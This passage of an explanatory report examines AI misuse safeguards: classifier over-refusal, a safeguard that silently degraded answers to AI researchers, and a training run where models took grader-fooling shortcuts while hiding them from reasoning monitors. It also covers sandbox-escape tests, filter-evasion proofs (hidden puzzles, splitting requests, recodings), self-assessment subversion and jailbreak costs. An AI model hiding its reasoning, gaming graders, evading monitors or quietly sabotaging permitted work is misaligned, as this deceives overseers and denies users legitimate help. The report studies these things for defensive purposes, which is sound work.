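| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can be word for word the same as a criminal's. The difference is who is asking and whether the owner has agreed, and a classifier can't verify either from the text. A more accurate classifier would therefore still block these requests, and could only reduce the errors in the two lower-risk categories.

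Those errors seem to be falling. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, although still more than Claude Opus 5, whose weaker hacking abilities let Anthropic use a narrower margin. Anthropic also now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because searching those is more often a technique of attackers who lack the source. The rule is a sensible guess about who is asking, but it blocks defenders who have to check a supplier's software without its source code.

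Even after these changes, Anthropic tells customers to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity work.

### Blocked questions about biology

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked because harmful and beneficial research can require the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists had to isolate toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic decided that releasing the model with a very broad classifier was better than delaying it by weeks or months for users outside biology.

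Independent testers saw the effect immediately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Benchmarks contain a larger share of difficult science questions than ordinary use, which helps explain why Anthropic reported a lower fallback rate of under 5% of sessions.

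In August Anthropic narrowed the block by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe the harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians could use it for more of their work.

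Patients, students and clinicians therefore got most of the gain. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

### Where the over-refusal comes from

The refusals trained into Fable 5.1's weights are much less of a problem. Anthropic tested the model without its classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model refused none of them when used directly through the API and 0.34% with the chat application's system prompt. These requests were not specifically from security professionals or biologists, so the figures can't be compared directly with the block rates above. But they suggest that most of the over-refusal Fable users experience comes from the classifiers.

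The trained refusals also let more through. By a deliberately strict standard, 5.3% of the model's responses to clearly harmful requests gave some help when it was used through the programming interface, compared with 0.5% with the chat application's system prompt.

Judging what the model is going to say, instead of what the user asked, can reduce unnecessary blocks. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that prompt classifiers refuse too often because they ignore the model's own training. A well-trained model often declines a risky request or answers with a warning, in which case blocking the prompt gains nothing. When Li and Zhan added several prompt classifiers to LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images and text, refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose substantially.

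Their alternative, OutGuard, reads the hidden states for the answer. The researchers trained it to treat refusals and cautionary answers as safe even when the prompt was harmful, and to flag only harmful answers. They report that it detects harmful content about as well as existing guardrails, with far less over-refusal. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since refusals of live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038% when the exchange classifier replaced the separate ones. But the exchange classifier still evaluates the prompt first, so reading the answer may not fully explain the drop.

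This approach can't help the penetration tester or the virologist, because the correct answer to their questions is itself dangerous. It also depends on the guarded model already being reasonably safe.

Users can help a developer find false alarms only if they know that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that identified requests about developing frontier language models and made the model less effective on them without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had interfered. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) quotes the apology in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

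For professionals with a legitimate need, Anthropic checks the customer instead of the text. Vetted life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser biology safeguards, and in September the company planned to do the same for cybersecurity. An attacker who can't get past the classifier may try to steal a vetted customer's access key. Anthropic already pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked keys, particularly those of organisations exempt from its classifiers.

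## What output filtering misses, and how whole systems compare

Better training data can correct many of a classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't help if the text the classifier reads lacks evidence of harm, or if the text never reaches the classifier. Computer scientists have proved some limits of the first kind, and Anthropic found a large gap of the second kind in its own systems.

### A proof about filters

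In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can block harmful prompts while letting innocent ones through. Without the second requirement, a filter could succeed by blocking every prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of work to solve. The maker chooses two primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $n$ and a number $r$, and asks for

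$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't have the primes must start with $r$ and square $t$ times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The maker can first reduce the exponent, $2^t$, modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p$ = 7, $q$ = 11, $r$ = 2 and $t$ = 10, the solver squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The maker reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and gets the same answer from $2^4$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger $t$.

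In the proof, a puzzle of this kind hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can hardly distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" only if its running time grows more slowly than $t^\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take fewer than about a million. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added about a quarter to the model's computation, which is far too much for the theorem to apply.

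The theorem also shows only that such models exist. Nobody has shown that an ordinary model behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues call their construction contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain in which an attacker stole over $60 million. Two other versions of the theorem cover slower filters, but in these the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. That would describe a model with a deliberate backdoor better than one tricked by an outsider.

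Even the purpose-built model writes its harmful answer in plain text, where an output classifier could catch it. A probe might detect the harmful request earlier, since the model has to decode the request before answering. The paper's conclusion is therefore about filters with no access to the model's internals.

A separate theorem applies to output filters, even those that use more computation than the model. It defines harm by an oracle that represents what would happen in the world, which neither the filter nor the model can consult. The output hides a puzzle that would take exponentially long to solve, but the oracle still counts the output as harmful. A person hoping for a recipe couldn't read this output either, so the theorem isn't much of a guide to misuse by chat users. It better fits Ball and colleagues' own example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain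 clients, where the harm may appear only once someone carries out the plan.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't contradict any of the assumptions behind these results. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats this limit, Anthropic's in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The filter theorems instead assume that repeated squaring has no shortcut or, in the versions with keys, that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. Anyone who can factor $n$ can already solve the repeated-squaring puzzle quickly, and factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades, so designers compensate by making $n$ larger.

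The output theorem is the most vulnerable, because it assumes that even filters running for exponential time can't solve the puzzle. But its construction lets $n$ grow polynomially with the quantity that sets the filter's time limit, so the argument would survive a moderately faster attack if $n$ were larger. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would make all of these assumptions false, and whether one exists is still an open problem.

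### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

A more practical limit needs no cryptography. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that a harmful text $w$ is made of parts $e_1$ to $e_n$ and a structure $S$ that combines them:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

The parts of a harmful program can each be harmless on their own. Ransomware, for instance, contains functions that ordinary software also needs. If a user gets these functions in separate conversations, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never checks the whole program. Retraining the filter to catch this would also make it block the harmless uses of each part.

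The danger is smaller than the formula suggests, though, because the user has to supply the structure. A model that will output every letter of the alphabet has in a sense released the parts of every recipe, but only someone who already has the recipe can put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and think the risk needs judging case by case. An expert who lacks only one component is a more realistic worry than a novice.

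The parts can also come from different models, as in Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude Fable 5.1, so neither model's filter receives the full exchange.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. If a text is harmful, a reversible recoding of it is just as harmful to a reader who can undo the recoding. A filter that sees only the output has no information about which recodings the reader can undo, so any output might be a recoded harmful text. The only consistent rules are then to permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any recoding exactly, and it doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. It is mainly useful for explaining why judging answers alone went wrong in practice.

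For programs, the paper relies on Rice's theorem, the result that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory. A filter can also block whatever it can't decide, though this causes over-refusal.

The paper recommends treating misuse as a security problem by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Monitoring helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and each of a user's requests is three times as common among attackers as among everyone else. One such request raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 0.003%. Ten of them, if they are independent, raise it to about 37%. A 0.003% chance is too low for a sensible filter to block the request, but a 37% chance is a good reason to review the account.

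### Review after the answer

Anthropic has built a review step that feeds this kind of monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and why.

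This filter is exactly as capable as the model it checks. Running one would normally take a lot of compute, but this filter reuses the calculations the model has just made in processing the conversation, which are still in memory. It adds under 2% to compute, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false positives at 1%. The stronger classifier is also a model and can miss harm, and harm that both miss doesn't lower the 78% figure. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned to assess conversations from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have inherited that model's blind spots.

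The method's detection rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four sizes to 96% for the largest, at a 1% false positive rate and apparently on a different set of conversations. Detection of cyberattacks hardly fell when the researchers removed all cyberattack examples from the training data, and the same was true of fraud. A probe trained on fixed labels would probably do worse on kinds of misuse missing from its training data, because self-assessment can draw on whatever the model has learned about harm.

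A 1% false-positive rate is much too high for blocking, at 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers refused. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 78 of them along with 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with many serious flags to its safety team. If false flags were independent, a user with 20 conversations a day would get three or more on only about one day in a thousand. But they cluster, because a virologist's harmless questions resemble each other, so a person still has to read the conversations.

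Self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when used as a live defence. When a reply is blocked, the attacker learns which attempt failed and can adjust and try again. Silent review hides this from the attacker, but it happens after the user has the answer. It is therefore useful against harm that takes many conversations, and does little about a single dangerous reply.

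The cases 凤凰网 lists are of the first kind. One API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

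A prompt that gets a model to produce a harmful answer may also get it to assess that answer as harmless. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from whatever influenced the main model. In the Any-Depth Alignment tests, Gemma classified nearly all of its own jailbroken answers as harmful when asked, so a model can reject an answer it has just given. But the 54% figure suggests that an attacker who adapts can often subvert both the answer and the assessment. A future model that deliberately deceived people in its answers could also do so in its assessments. O’Shei expects providers to keep both self-assessment and separate classifiers, which seems right.

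Reviewing conversations together also requires someone to store them, and Anthropic has agreed to retain nothing from some business customers. In November 2026, it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for these customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the tool looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

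### Traffic that bypassed the filters

A classifier can't catch harmful requests it doesn't process. If it processes a share $c$ of harmful requests and detects a share $d$ of those, the system stops $c \times d$ of the total. With full coverage and $d$ = 99%, 1% get through. If 2% of harmful requests take a route without the classifier, about 3% get through, and attackers who learn of the route will use it more.

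The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic began deploying models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with Claude.

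The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached any later review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

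This is reassuring about what happened, but if Sonnet 5 judged only the human messages, it could have missed requests that look harmless without the answer. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. It now rates the risk that its models posed in February 2026 as low, up from its original rating of very low.

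An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Neither failure involved a jailbreak, and no test of the classifiers would have revealed them. A configuration error can completely remove any safeguard outside the weights. Refusals trained into the model would still have applied to the contractors, unless they were using versions without that training. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable, so it is unclear how common such gaps are.

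### Training against what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. This works only while the text reflects what the model is doing, and training can weaken that connection.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for taking a shortcut that fools the grader, and 0.5 on average for doing the task properly. If a penalty of 0.8 applies whenever the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut, the reward for taking it falls to 0.2 when the model mentions it but stays at 1 when it doesn't. Training then discourages the model from mentioning the shortcut, but still favours taking it over doing the task properly.

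*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

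Like the monitor in the GRAFT experiments, an output classifier stays more useful as an independent check if it isn't part of the reward.

A model's reasoning can also become hidden without any such penalty. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. When told in tests to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions. The Institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

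How much the loss of readable reasoning matters depends on the threat. A chat user can only use a dangerous recipe if it appears in the answer, so an output classifier can still catch it however the model arrived at it. But a model that pursues its own aims through a series of ordinary-looking actions may never write anything harmful. In that case, losing readable reasoning removes some of the best evidence a monitor has and makes probes on the hidden states more important.

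### What it costs to break a whole system

An attacker faces all of a provider's safeguards at once, and can choose between providers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions. It broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated what an attacker with this toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

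| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cybersecurity |

The two strongest results are lower bounds, so they don't show which of the two models is harder to break. If 3,000 attempts at $1 each all failed, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or $1,000 per success. FAR.AI adds that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and that it held back some attacks. For some models, expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

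The costs measure how hard an attack is to find. They seem to leave out account review, which might well detect someone sending thousands of hostile prompts. They also don't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. Grok's low price matters more if its answers are as useful as those of other models, because an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough.

A developer needs a further step to turn such a figure into an estimate of risk. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes one for a hypothetical developer. Testers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and a model of how much the AI would help attackers converts this into a level of risk. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse a system if it took ten minutes, but only 20 would persist for 50 hours. Raising the required effort from ten minutes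 to 50 hours would then prevent 98% of the misuse, even though a jailbreak still exists. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of persistent attackers, which is very hard to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also found that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert time can't be compared directly with dollars of automated search, and the definitions of success also differ. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

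None of these comparisons can show which layer makes a system strong. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 differ in their training, classifiers, thresholds and much else. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. This is plausible, but the test didn't measure what changes when a layer is switched off. Sharma and colleagues did test one model with and without its classifiers.

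Even separate measurements of each layer don't simply multiply. The chance that an attack gets past both refusal training and a classifier is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{training fails}) \times P(\text{classifier fails} \mid \text{training fails})$$

If training fails on 10% of attacks and the classifier on 5%, both fail on 0.5% when their mistakes are unrelated. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the training, both fail on 5%. Only a test of the combined system can show where its failure rate falls between these figures, which is the best reason to run tests like the leaderboard.

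All four models on the leaderboard run on their developers' servers. With an open-weight model, no provider can review the attacker's account, and Arditi and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove the refusals for even less than the $24 for Grok's weakest domain.
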